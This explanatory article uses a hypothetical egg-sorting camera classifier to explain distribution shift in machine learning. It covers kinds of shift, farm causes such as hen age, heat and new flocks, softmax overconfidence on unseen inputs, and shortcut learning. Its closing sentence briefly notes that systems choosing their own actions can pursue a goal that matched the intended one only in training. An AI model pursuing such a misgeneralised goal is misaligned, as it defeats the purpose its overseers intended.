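# Distribution shift when a deployed system's surroundings change: new egg types on a farm and what they mean for reliable automation

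## An egg-sorting machine and the data it learned from

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning system and the data the system receives in use. Such a system learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so it tends to work on inputs that resemble those examples, with few guarantees about other inputs. "Distribution" is used in its statistical sense, meaning how often each kind of input occurs, along with its correct answer. When a spam filter receives a new style of spam, or a diagnostic model is used at a hospital with different patients, its error rate can rise even though the software has not changed.

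In this hypothetical example, a farm rolls 15,000 eggs an hour under a camera. Software labels each photograph sound, cracked or dirty, and a mechanical arm pushes the egg into the matching lane. The farm trained the software on photographs of eggs laid by one young flock of brown hens. At launch, the software gets 2% of eggs wrong, or 300 an hour.

*Deep Learning Systems for Automatic Egg Grading* (Chai, 2025) describes a similar machine from the University of Georgia. A neural network sorts eggs into classes such as cracked, bloody and non-standard size, while a second model estimates each egg's weight from its length and width. The best accuracy was 94.8%, so about one egg in twenty was misclassified, even with the camera on a tripod. The invented 2% error rate is optimistic by comparison, though the comparison is rough because the classes differ.

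### Training, and the eggs kept back

The farm's software is a classifier, a function that takes in a photograph and returns a class. To build it, the staff photograph, for example, 50,000 eggs, and a human grader labels each photograph with the right class. A training program runs the photographs through the function, compares each output with the grader's label, scores the mismatch, and adjusts the function's many numbers to improve the score, repeating the process many times. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the average mismatch on the training photographs the empirical risk, and training consists mostly of reducing it. No one writes down what a crack is. The numbers come to reflect whatever patterns in the pixels go with the grader's labels, whether or not those patterns make sense.

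A good score on the training photographs proves little, because a function with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce 50,000 labels without capturing anything about cracks in general. So developers keep some photographs out of training and test on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. If the farm holds out 10,000 eggs and the classifier gets 200 wrong, its measured error rate is 2%. The usual margin for sampling error puts the true rate between about 1.7% and 2.3%.

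That margin accounts only for chance in which eggs were held out. The held-out eggs came from the same hens in the same weeks under the same lamp as the training eggs, so any accidental pattern that helped in training also helps in the test. D2L gives the example of a company that trains a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector does very well on test images from the same engine but fails badly in a real car, because the engine drew every roadside with the same texture and the detector relied on it.

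### Expected error under P and under Q

Call the distribution behind the training and held-out eggs P, and the distribution of the eggs on the belt today Q. The classifier's expected error under P is

R(P) = Σ P(x, y) · [f(x) ≠ y]

The sum runs over every possible photograph x and class y. P(x, y) is how often that pair turns up, and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier f gets the photograph wrong and 0 if it gets it right. R(Q) is the same sum with Q(x, y) in place of P(x, y). Since f is identical in both, all that moves is the weights: photographs that f gets wrong may have been rare under P and common under Q. (Every mistake counts equally here, although a cracked egg in a box of sound ones presumably costs the farm more than a sound egg in the cracked lane.)

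The held-out test estimates R(P), but the farm's income depends on R(Q), and R(P) can't be used to estimate R(Q) without some assumption about how P and Q are related. D2L gives the extreme example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs becoming "cats". The pictures would look exactly as before, so inspecting them could not reveal the change, but a classifier with 2% error would now have 98%. Some theoretical work tries to bound R(Q) by R(P) plus a measure of how far apart the distributions are, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) is a recent contribution. A farm can use such a bound only if someone can measure that gap, which requires eggs from Q.

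According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracy figures from standard test datasets fail to carry over even to similar datasets, but the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well. A farmer choosing between two sorting machines could therefore put some trust in a test where one beat the other, but much less in the 2% figure.

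### Four ways the eggs can change

It helps to split the distribution into factors, which can be done in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often a photograph occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance of each class given the photograph. P(y) is the share of each class, and P(x | y) describes what eggs of that class look like. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

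*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), while P(y | x) stays the same. A few months after launch, most of the farm's eggs are larger and paler than the ones in the training photographs, but what counts as a crack has not changed. A correct model needs no adjustment for this kind of shift. Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the example of a smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the lung-cancer risk of someone with given habits. A model that is only approximately correct can fail, however, just as a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve may be a fair fit there and a very poor one further along.

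Ben-David raises a sharper objection in the same book, which is that test inputs are hardly ever the same as training inputs. No two photographs of eggs are identical, so the farm has no earlier answer for any of today's photographs. Assuming that the right answer for any given photograph has not changed therefore rules out almost nothing. The assumption helps only alongside another one, such as that similar-looking eggs belong in the same class.

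*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays put: the shares of the classes move, but each class looks as it did. Suppose cracked eggs go from 5% of the total to 10%. The classifier's error rate within each class does not budge, and the overall rate rises anyway (all figures invented):

| Class | Share at launch | Share later | Error rate within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 92% | 87% | 1% |
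| Cracked | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Dirty | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| All eggs | 100% | 100% | 2.0% at launch, 2.7% later |

The best answer for doubtful photographs also changes. For example, a faint line might have been a crack one time in three at launch and a harmless mark otherwise. With the new shares, it is a crack slightly more than half the time, so a sorter that still passes these eggs as sound is now wrong about them more often than right.

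*Concept drift* is a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, the farm's main buyer might rewrite the grading rule so that eggs with hairline cracks, which used to pass as sound, now count as cracked. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from medicine, the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction and so changed which patients count as having sepsis. On the farm, the eggs need not change, so checking only the photographs will miss this kind of shift.

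A *new class* is a kind of input for which the classifier has no correct output. Suppose a hen lays a soft-shelled egg, which has a membrane and hardly any shell. The egg isn't sound, cracked or dirty, but the arm will push it into one of those lanes anyway. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines the situation formally. The training data contain k classes, and a class numbered k + 1, absent from training, may appear in use. The old classes may change in frequency but not in appearance. Human record-keepers had the same problem with COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020. Butler and colleagues note that earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

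If the farm buys hens that lay white eggs, the eggs are a new type, but a sound one should still be labelled "sound", so their arrival is covariate shift. The classifier may or may not label them correctly.

### Where the names come from

Researchers studied the problem before it had its current names. Storkey credits the economist James Heckman with the first solution, in 1974, to the bias that arises when some cases are more likely than others to drop out of a sample. Hidetoshi Shimodaira came up with "covariate shift" for the title of a paper published in 2000. Years later, someone at a Tokyo workshop asked why it was called that, and Shimodaira, who was in the audience, concluded that the name was not self-explanatory. The term "dataset shift" came with the book that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, which grew out of a 2006 workshop at a machine-learning conference.

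Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues then tried to standardize the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). They found six other labels in use for roughly the same idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between training and test distributions. The term covered covariate shift, prior probability shift (now usually called label shift) and concept shift (also called concept drift). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this three-way division.

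They also held that covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the class, and label shift only where the class causes the inputs, a condition that most later writers dropped. A crack causes the line in the photograph, so on a strict reading the farm could never have covariate shift. According to D2L, however, the covariate-shift assumption can hold in either causal direction if each input has a single correct label. This is true of most egg photographs, but not of those with faint lines.

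Papers differ on which kind of distribution shift covers new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) places them under label shift, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) places them under concept or semantic shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats them as a separate category called "semantic shift". Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

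Real changes rarely fit a single type of shift. A replacement flock might lay paler eggs, crack more of them and produce the odd soft-shelled one, all in the same week. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that shifts in both factors at once were rarer than the pure kinds, and considered them impossible to solve. But Butler and colleagues call such joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare", and according to *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the data-checking tool DataEval, real events often involve all three standard types. None of these sources gives a count, but a new flock seems unlikely to change only one thing.

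Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, using over 100,000 models. Several shifts together usually hurt performance more than a single shift, but when one shift was severe, milder ones tended to add little. The study looked at shifts in image attributes such as colour and background, so the result does not cover a rewritten grading rule.

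### What a new type does to the average

One kind of mixture allows an exact sum. Suppose the old eggs keep coming just as before, and a new type now makes up a share *a* of the belt. Storkey's name for this is mixture component shift: each source of data stays the same and only the proportions change. The expected error is then a weighted average:

total error = (1 − a) × old error + a × error on the new type

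If *a*, the share of new eggs, is 2%, the error on old eggs is still 2%, and the classifier gets every new egg wrong, then the total error is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0396, or 3.96%. Each hour, that is 294 mistakes among 14,700 old eggs and 300 among 300 new ones. The number of mistakes has almost doubled, but accuracy has only fallen from 98% to just over 96%, so the machine may still seem to work. If new eggs made up 10% of the total, the error would be 11.8%, and somebody would surely notice.

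The farm doesn't know *a*, but Garg and colleagues worked out when it can be recovered from unlabelled inputs. Roughly, there must be some photographs that the new type never produces. If dark-brown eggs were 40% of the belt and are now 39.2%, and the old eggs are otherwise unchanged, then a new type that is never dark brown makes up 2% of the eggs. Without a region like that, it may be impossible to determine the share.

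An overall accuracy figure is "a weighted average dominated by its largest groups" (*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, 2026), so it can hide poor performance on smaller ones. In medical imaging this problem is called hidden stratification, which *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a subgroup of patients with support devices for whom a classifier was 91% accurate but caught only 15% of the true cases. True cases made up roughly one in twelve of the subgroup, working back from the published figures, so labelling everyone healthy would have matched that accuracy.

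The usual remedy is to report results for each group, including the worst. This worked for the clinical classifier because the test data already included the patients it failed on. The farm's held-out eggs all came from one flock of brown hens and included none of the new type, so breaking down the test results by group would not reveal the failure.

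## How seasons, flocks and equipment change the eggs a camera sees

The farm's training photographs cover a few weeks in the life of one flock. After that, the hens age, the weather turns, and the farm buys new birds and eventually replaces a lamp. These events change the photographs in different ways and at very different speeds, and the staff can predict most of them.

### The same hens, forty weeks later

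Brown-egg hens lay bigger and paler eggs as they age. *Transcriptomic analysis of the liver in aged laying hens* attributes the fading mainly to egg size, because the same amount of pigment or less is spread over a larger shell.

Sirri, Zampiga and Berardinelli (2021), in *Effects of genotype and age on eggshell cuticle coverage and color profile*, measured this on 4,320 brown eggs from Italian commercial farms. The eggs came from three strains of hen, labelled A, B and C, with 480 eggs per strain in each of three age bands. A colorimeter, which measures reflected colour, gave every shell a lightness score from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and a redness score. The averages for the youngest and oldest hens were:

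| Strain | Lightness, 20–30 weeks | Lightness, 60–70 weeks | Redness, 20–30 weeks | Redness, 60–70 weeks | Weight, 20–30 weeks | Weight, 60–70 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.6 | 60.6 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 60.5 g | 64.2 g |
| B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 61.4 g | 62.6 g |
| C | 59.6 | 62.1 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 60.3 g | 61.4 g |

Strain A's shell lightness rises by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and 2.1 of those points come before the hens reach 50 weeks. The total rise is nearly as large as the standard deviation among eggs from young strain A hens, which is 3.3. If lightness follows a bell curve, the average egg from the old hens is paler than about four in five eggs from the young ones. The eggs also become less alike, with the standard deviation growing to 3.7 in strain A and 4.2 in the other two strains. *Research Progress on Genetic Factors of Poultry Egg Quality* mentions a similar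 increase in variation among Rhode Island Red hens after 55 weeks, in a passage on shell strength.

With age, strain B gains less than half as much lightness as strain A but loses more redness, so a correction worked out on one strain would be wrong for the other.

The fading is a very slow covariate shift, with strain A's lightness changing by less than a tenth of a point a week. It also repeats, because free-range hens in the UK lay for around 60 weeks, according to Gray, Malcolm and colleagues (2024) in *Can eggshells indicate stressor exposure in free-range laying hens?*, and then the farm replaces them. If the new birds are young hens of the same strain, the eggs look like the training photographs again. A farm with several flocks of different ages may hardly notice these changes, because the average of the mixture on the belt stays about the same.

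### Hot houses and wet ground

Hens have no sweat glands, so they pant in the heat. Panting lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood and makes the blood more alkaline, which leaves less calcium carbonate for building shells. A review by Jongbo, Borba and colleagues (2026), in *Heat stress in livestock under tropical climates*, reports that heat stress leads to smaller eggs, thinner and weaker shells, and more eggs that are soft-shelled, speckled or misshapen.

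Freitas, Tinôco and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Variability of External Egg Quality in Vertical Naturally Ventilated Caged Aviaries*, compared winter and summer eggs from a farm in Minas Gerais, Brazil, whose hen houses are ventilated through open sides instead of by fans. They examined 900 white eggs in July 2016 and 900 in January 2017, both from hens in the same five age groups. The houses were only about five degrees warmer in summer, at 26 to 27 °C, but the shells were nearly 10% thinner, averaging 0.381 mm against 0.421 mm in winter. Summer shells were also lighter (5.6 g against 5.9 g), and whole eggs weighed 2 to 5 g less, depending on the hens' age.

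The summer eggs had a slightly higher specific gravity, which doesn't fit the other results because it usually goes with a stronger shell. With only one winter and one summer to compare, it is hard to say how much the 10% would vary from year to year, though the direction agrees with the rest of the heat research.

The effects of age and heat on egg weight can also cancel out. The 86-week-old hens laid eggs averaging 62.5 g in summer, and the 43-week-old hens laid eggs averaging 62.4 g in winter. Someone looking only at weight could not tell the old flock in the heat from the much younger one in the cool.

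The camera can't measure shell thickness, but thin shells presumably break more often on the way to the sorter, so it photographs more cracked eggs, which is label shift. Soft-shelled eggs also become more common, and the farm's classifier has no class for them. Heat can arrive within days and returns every summer, and Jongbo and colleagues note that damage to the hen's reproductive system can outlast the hot weather.

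Mud is another seasonal problem when hens can go outdoors. Rizzi (2020), in *Yield Performance, Laying Behaviour Traits and Egg Quality*, kept small flocks of four breeds outdoors in northern Italy from summer into autumn. For Hy-Line Brown, a common commercial hen, the share of dirty eggs rose from less than 5% in the first eight weeks of the trial to just under 20% in the last four. Rizzi attributes this to damp ground, since hens that went to the nest straight from outside soiled their eggs, while a breed that stayed indoors before laying kept them cleaner. The hens also got older during the trial, so the weather may not explain the whole increase.

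In the running example, 3% of the farm's eggs were dirty at launch. If the hens go outdoors, a wet October could make that share several times larger without changing what a dirty egg looks like.

### A different flock

Replacing one strain with another changes shell colour more than ageing does. At 20 to 30 weeks, strain B's average lightness in the Italian data was 63.3 and strain A's was 57.6. This 5.7-point gap is nearly twice the lightness strain A gains over its whole laying life. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average egg from a young strain B hen is paler than about 96% of eggs from young strain A hens. Both strains lay brown eggs, and their average weights differ by less than a gram, so a farm might not learn of the colour difference from the delivery note for the new birds.

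When a new flock replaces the old one, the eggs on the belt change within a day. This is covariate shift again, but usually with some label shift, because breeds differ in behaviour as well as shell colour. One of the traditional Italian breeds in Rizzi's trial, Robusta maculata, crowded into the nests and broke eggs there, and the contents dirtied the others. At the start of the trial, 35% of its eggs were dirty.

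*Eggshell color Eggsplained* (2023), an article from the breeding company Hendrix Genetics, lists white, tinted, blue, green and dark brown shells as well as brown. Commercial equipment isn't always designed to classify all of these colours. Gray and colleagues used data from a packing plant whose machines score shell colour from 0 for white to 9 for dark brown. They left out three flocks that laid blue eggs, which don't fit well on a scale from white to brown.

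A farm rarely introduces a new strain, and plans the change months ahead because it has to order the birds. A packing company switches between types of egg routinely. Poultry News reported that the British packer LJ Fairburn & Son handled 84 types of egg, including organic and blue ones, and delivered more than 17 million eggs a week. A sorter there must cope with a change of egg whenever a new batch arrives, though the packer knows which batch it is.

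### Sudden changes in hens that stay put

Shell colour can also change within days while the flock stays the same. A common cause is infectious bronchitis, a viral disease of chickens. According to UF/IFAS Extension's *Infectious Bronchitis and Its Effect on Egg Production and Egg Quality*, pale eggs can appear two to five days after exposure and continue for several weeks. The virus also thins and deforms the shells, so the farm gets covariate shift and label shift together, without warning. Hens infected early in life may lay misshapen eggs permanently.

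Feed can also change shell colour. In *Downregulation of ALAS1 by nicarbazin treatment underlies the reduced synthesis of protoporphyrin*, Samiullah, Roberts and Wu (2017) gave 15 brown-egg hens feed containing nicarbazin, a drug for a parasitic gut disease, and compared them with 15 hens on ordinary feed. The brown pigment in the treated hens' shells fell steadily day by day, while egg weight and shell thickness stayed the same. This is close to a pure case of covariate shift, since only the colour changes. According to Engormix's *Factors causing poor pigmentation*, pale eggs can appear within 24 hours. The effect reverses once the drug stops. A farm would only cause this by accident, and NC State Extension advises keeping nicarbazin out of laying hens' feed altogether. Its chart of shell defects also lists gas leaks from heaters and long-term stress as causes of off-colour eggs.

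The best evidence on a sudden change across many farms comes from 2022, when the UK government ordered keepers to shut free-range hens indoors because of bird flu. Gray and colleagues compared packing-plant records from 37 English flocks just before and just after the order took effect. Shells became weaker in 29 flocks and darker in 26. The average changes were small, 0.12 points on a ten-point strength scale and 0.09 points on the ten-point colour scale, and with so few days of data, ordinary daily variation could account for part of them. The total share of substandard eggs fell in 22 of the flocks, so a farm tracking only that total would have seen no sign of a problem.

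### Blood, brown pigment and a detector made for white eggs

Some equipment depends on an assumption about the eggs that nobody notices until it fails. Blood detection is a well-documented case. Suppose the farm adds a blood detector to its line. A blood spot comes from a small vessel that breaks while the egg is forming, and it is harmless but puts customers off. According to the University of Alberta's *What are blood spots* (2017), fewer than 1% of eggs have one, and electronic detectors miss some of them, especially in brown eggs.

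The usual blood detector shines light through the egg and measures how much comes out at two wavelengths. Blood absorbs light strongly at 577 nanometres and much less at 597. A large or thick-shelled egg dims both readings by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the blood.

This works well for white eggs, whose shells absorb almost the same amount of light at both wavelengths. Schouenborg explains in *Method and device for detecting undesired matter in eggs*, a patent for a Dutch equipment company, that brown shells absorb extra light around 577 nanometres. A clean brown egg therefore produces a gap between the two readings, just as blood does.

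The patent's remedy is a fixed correction. The operator first runs clean white eggs through the machine to set a reference. Clean brown eggs come next, and from these the operator works out the fraction that makes their two readings equal. In use, the machine treats any egg that lets through less than about 75% of the white reference as brown, and multiplies its 597 reading by that fraction before subtracting. In the invented figures below, the fraction is 0.9 and the machine rejects any egg with a gap above 4:

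| Egg | Reading at 597 nm | Reading at 577 nm | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, clean | 100 | 100 | 0 | none needed |
| White, with blood | 100 | 92 | 8 | none needed |
| Brown, clean | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Brown, with blood | 60 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Very dark brown, clean | 40 | 31 | 9 | 5 |

Without the correction, the machine throws out every clean brown egg, but with it, the machine passes the clean brown egg and rejects the bloody one. It still rejects the clean egg in the last row, because that shell is darker than the shells the 0.9 is based on. Schouenborg writes that one fraction serves for all brown eggs, but also describes a refinement that uses colour sensors to sort eggs into white, light brown and dark brown, with a separate fraction for each shade of brown. The sensors also help distinguish thick white shells from thin brown ones, which are hard to tell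 apart by brightness alone. The simpler version may work less well for an ageing flock, if some shells fade enough to pass the 75% mark and so don't get the correction.

Whether this is concept drift or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the gap between two readings, bringing in brown eggs is concept drift, because a gap of 6 means blood in a white egg but not in a brown one. If the input also includes shell colour, the right answer for each combination of gap and colour stays the same, so the change is covariate shift. The patent's correction in effect turns concept drift into covariate shift by adding information that the original detector left out.

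The European Patent Office's *Method and device for detecting blood in eggs* (2000) goes back to a Dutch filing of 1997, and detecting blood in eggs is still difficult. Feng, Ding and colleagues write in *Detection of blood spots in eggs by hyperspectral transmittance imaging* (2019) that success is "highly dependent on shell color". Their practical model, which uses readings at several wavelengths, classified 96.43% of eggs correctly, but all the eggs were light brown. The Dutch manufacturer Moba says in *Detecting blood spots in white and brown eggs* that its current detector works even on the darkest brown shells. This sales page gives no error rates, so a buyer with dark eggs should still ask for a trial. The age of the hens adds to the difficulty. In one strain described in *Influence of Genotype on Productivity and Egg Quality of Three Hen Strains*, older hens had blood and meat spots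 more often.

### Washers, lamps, belts and barns

Staff cause the remaining changes themselves, often without thinking of them as changes to the eggs.

Packers in the United States, Australia, Japan and Sweden routinely wash eggs, but under European Union rules class A eggs, the grade for ordinary sale, should not be washed. If the farm puts a washer ahead of its camera, most dirty eggs disappear from the photographs (label shift), and the remaining shells may be wet and shiny (covariate shift). Washing may also remove some of the colour, because it can damage the cuticle, the thin outermost coating of the shell. It is unclear how much colour would be lost. According to a second guide from UF/IFAS Extension, most of the pigment is in the cuticle, but Samiullah and colleagues put the share at 13 to 20%, with the rest in the shell layer underneath.

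A new lamp with a warmer tint makes every shell look browner, and a replacement camera may sharpen edges or record colours differently. The eggs and their correct labels stay the same, but every photograph changes at once. Dust on the lens and the slow dimming of a lamp also change the photographs, but gradually, and nobody records a date for those changes.

A faster belt blurs the photographs more. At 15,000 eggs an hour, 4.2 eggs pass the camera each second. Suppose they travel in single file, 8 cm apart, and the shutter stays open for two thousandths of a second (both figures invented). Each egg then moves about 0.7 mm during the exposure. Doubling the speed doubles the blur to 1.3 mm, which could hide a hairline crack. This is worse than a change of colour, because a blurred photograph of a cracked egg may look the same as one of a sound egg, and more training can't recover a crack that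 isn't in the picture. The packing plant in Gray and colleagues' study avoids this problem by tapping each egg with small steel balls and listening for cracks, a method that shouldn't depend on the lamp or the shell's colour either.

*Housing.* Moving hens from cages to barns lets them lay on the floor instead of in the nest, and unlike a seasonal change, the move doesn't reverse. On cage-free farms, floor eggs can make up as much as 10 to 15% of the total, according to Chai (2022), in *Robots for Promoting Poultry and Egg Production*, and they pick up bacteria from litter and manure. If 10% of a farm's eggs come from the floor after the move, half of those are dirty (the half is a guess), and the other 90% stay at the old rate of 3%, the dirty share rises to 7.7%. Bits of litter stuck to a shell may also look unlike any dirt in the training photographs.

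### What the staff know beforehand

A farmer can learn of most of these changes before the affected eggs reach the camera. The hatch date gives the hens' age on any future day, and the order for new birds shows their strain months ahead. The farmer also has the weather forecast, the invoice for the lamp and the plans for building work on the barn. The bird-flu housing order was officially announced. The classifier has none of this information because its only input is a photograph.

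Knowing when a change will happen does not tell staff how it will affect the eggs, though. Earlier research had found that stressed hens lay paler brown eggs, but Gray and colleagues saw the opposite after the 2022 housing order. Staff who correctly expected the order to affect their eggs might still have prepared for the wrong colour. A smaller number of unexpected changes, such as disease, a feed mistake or a dirty lens, leave no paperwork at all.

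The table sorts the causes by how fast they act, whether they recur and how much notice staff get. Times that don't come from the studies above are estimates for an ordinary farm.

| Cause | Speed | Does it come back? | Advance warning | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing hens | Months | With every flock | Full, from the hatch date | Covariate |
| Hot weather | Days to weeks | Every summer | Days, from the forecast | Label, new class |
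| Wet ground, outdoor hens | Days to weeks | Most autumns | Days, from the forecast | Label |
| New flock, same strain | A day | About every 60 weeks | Months | Covariate, back towards the training photographs |
| New strain or shell colour | A day | Rarely on a farm, constantly at a packer | Months on a farm, the day's schedule at a packer | Covariate, some label |
| Infectious bronchitis | 2 to 5 days | Unpredictably | None | Covariate and label |
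| Nicarbazin in the feed | A day or more | Only by mistake | None | Covariate |
| Bird-flu housing order | By the next day | Unpredictably | Short, from the announcement | Covariate, small |
| New lamp, camera or belt speed | At once | Now and then | Full, since staff do it | Covariate |
| Dusty lens, dimming lamp | Weeks | Until somebody cleans or replaces it | None | Covariate |
| Washer ahead of the camera | At once | Once | Months | Label and covariate |
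| Cages to barns | Weeks | Once | Months | Label, some covariate |
| Rewritten grading rule | On a set date | Now and then | Usually weeks or more | Concept drift |

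## What a classifier does with a kind of egg it has never seen

Suppose the farm agrees to pack eggs for two neighbours, one with hens that lay blue eggs and one with ducks. The farmer knows which days the crates will arrive, but nobody retrains the classifier, and all its training photographs show brown eggs. *Duck Egg Crack Detection Using an Adaptive CNN Ensemble with Multi-Light Channels* (Chaowalittawin, Krungseanmuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that duck eggs are white, light green or sometimes pink, with much thicker shells than hen eggs. Cracks are also hard to see on a white duck shell.

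The blue eggs are an example of covariate shift, while the duck eggs are a new class if the farm has to keep them out of the boxes of hens' eggs. In both cases, the classifier's last step picks one of its three labels.

### Three scores and a forced choice

For each photograph, the network's final layer produces one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares:

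share of class k = e^(score of k) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Say a duck egg gets the invented scores 4, 1 and 0:

| Class | Score | e^score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 54.6 | 94% |
| Cracked | 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| Dirty | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |

The shares sum to one (the table is off by a point because of rounding), and the arm moves the egg to the lane with the largest share. The classifier has no share for "none of these". *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption, which means that every input, however strange, has to go to some class.

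The percentage depends only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 have the same gaps as 4, 1 and 0, so they also give 94%. An egg that matches all three classes badly can therefore get the same percentage as one that matches "sound" well. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, which shows which known class fits best but not whether any of them fits. For this reason, some methods for flagging unfamiliar items use the raw scores.

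### Why 94% is not the chance of being right

The percentages are meaningful for eggs like the ones in training. The usual training penalty for a photograph is −log(share given to the right class), and a network that minimised it perfectly would output the true chance of each class. Among held-out brown eggs given a 94% share for "sound", about 94 in 100 would then be sound, which the staff can check by counting.

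Real networks tend to be overconfident even on the task they were trained for, because training keeps pushing the scores apart on photographs they already label correctly. If a sound egg scores 4, 1 and 0, the label is already right and the penalty is 0.066. Raising the top score to 6 lifts that label's share to 99% and cuts the penalty to 0.009.

Duck eggs have no such count, because no duck egg contributed to the penalty. If duck eggs are a new class, the chance that "sound" is the right label is zero, whatever share the classifier gives it.

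Real classifiers vary a lot in how often they confidently label a kind of thing they have never seen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained classifiers on three collections of plankton images and left some categories out of training. The classifiers were 96 to 98% accurate on the kinds they had trained on. They gave a confidence of at least 90% to about 90% of the familiar images, but also to 28%, 50% and 39% of the images from the left-out categories in the three collections. Low confidence therefore helps identify unfamiliar images, but it misses many of them.

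A more capable network does not necessarily handle unseen types better. Chen and colleagues tested systems on aircraft photographs after leaving half of the aircraft types out of training. The system accepted a photograph as a known type only if its confidence passed a threshold. Replacing an older image network with a stronger one raised the proportion of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But among the unseen types that got at least 90% confidence, the proportion it accepted as known also rose, from 48% to 87%.

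### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common family of networks, confidence rises as inputs get stranger.

These networks combine weighted sums with an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As a result, the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the pixel values. If all the pixel values of almost any photograph are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and have no dents. Each score then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates, one score moves steadily ahead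 of the others, and its share approaches 100%. For example, if the scores 4, 1 and 0 grew in proportion, doubling them would give the top class a share of 99.7%, and tripling them would give it 99.99%.

A photograph can't go that far, since no pixel is brighter than white, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images. In their experiments, a network trained on small colour photographs in ten categories averaged a top share of 95% on its own test photographs. It averaged 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories, and 83% on random noise. An even split across the ten categories would be 10%. The effect was much weaker in a network trained on handwritten digits, which averaged 49% on small grey photographs.

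This behaviour comes from the type of network. Hein and colleagues also showed that in a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to training examples, all the scores approach zero for inputs far from those examples. With three classes, the nearly equal scores give each class a probability of about a third. The arm would still push the egg into some lane, but the classifier's confidence would at least be low.

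They also trained ordinary networks to spread their confidence evenly across the classes when shown noise images. This cut average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26%. On photographs of other everyday objects, which look more like the training photographs, average confidence stayed at 76%. A blue egg on the usual belt is more like those everyday objects than like noise, so this training would probably help little on the farm.

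A newer result limits where the theorem applies. Many recent networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied idealised, infinitely wide networks. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs, while a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the outputs bounded. Small real networks behaved the same way in their experiments. However, the work is about predicting quantities rather than classes, and bounded scores can still give one class a very high share. With three classes, a score 10 higher than both the others gives a share of 99.99%.

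### Shortcuts

A blue egg is not far from the training photographs in Hein and colleagues' sense, because it is still an oval on the same belt under the same lamp. The label the network gives it depends on which features of brown eggs the network learned to use.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but does no better than guessing when the stars and moons appear in other corners, because it learned their positions and not their shapes. Either rule fits the training pictures,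 so nothing in them indicates which one the designers intended.

In one real case, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Clean shell was brown in every training photograph from the farm. A network could do well in training by treating any patch that isn't brown as dirt, but it would then send clean blue eggs to the dirty lane. Systems that choose their own actions can fail similarly, by learning a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

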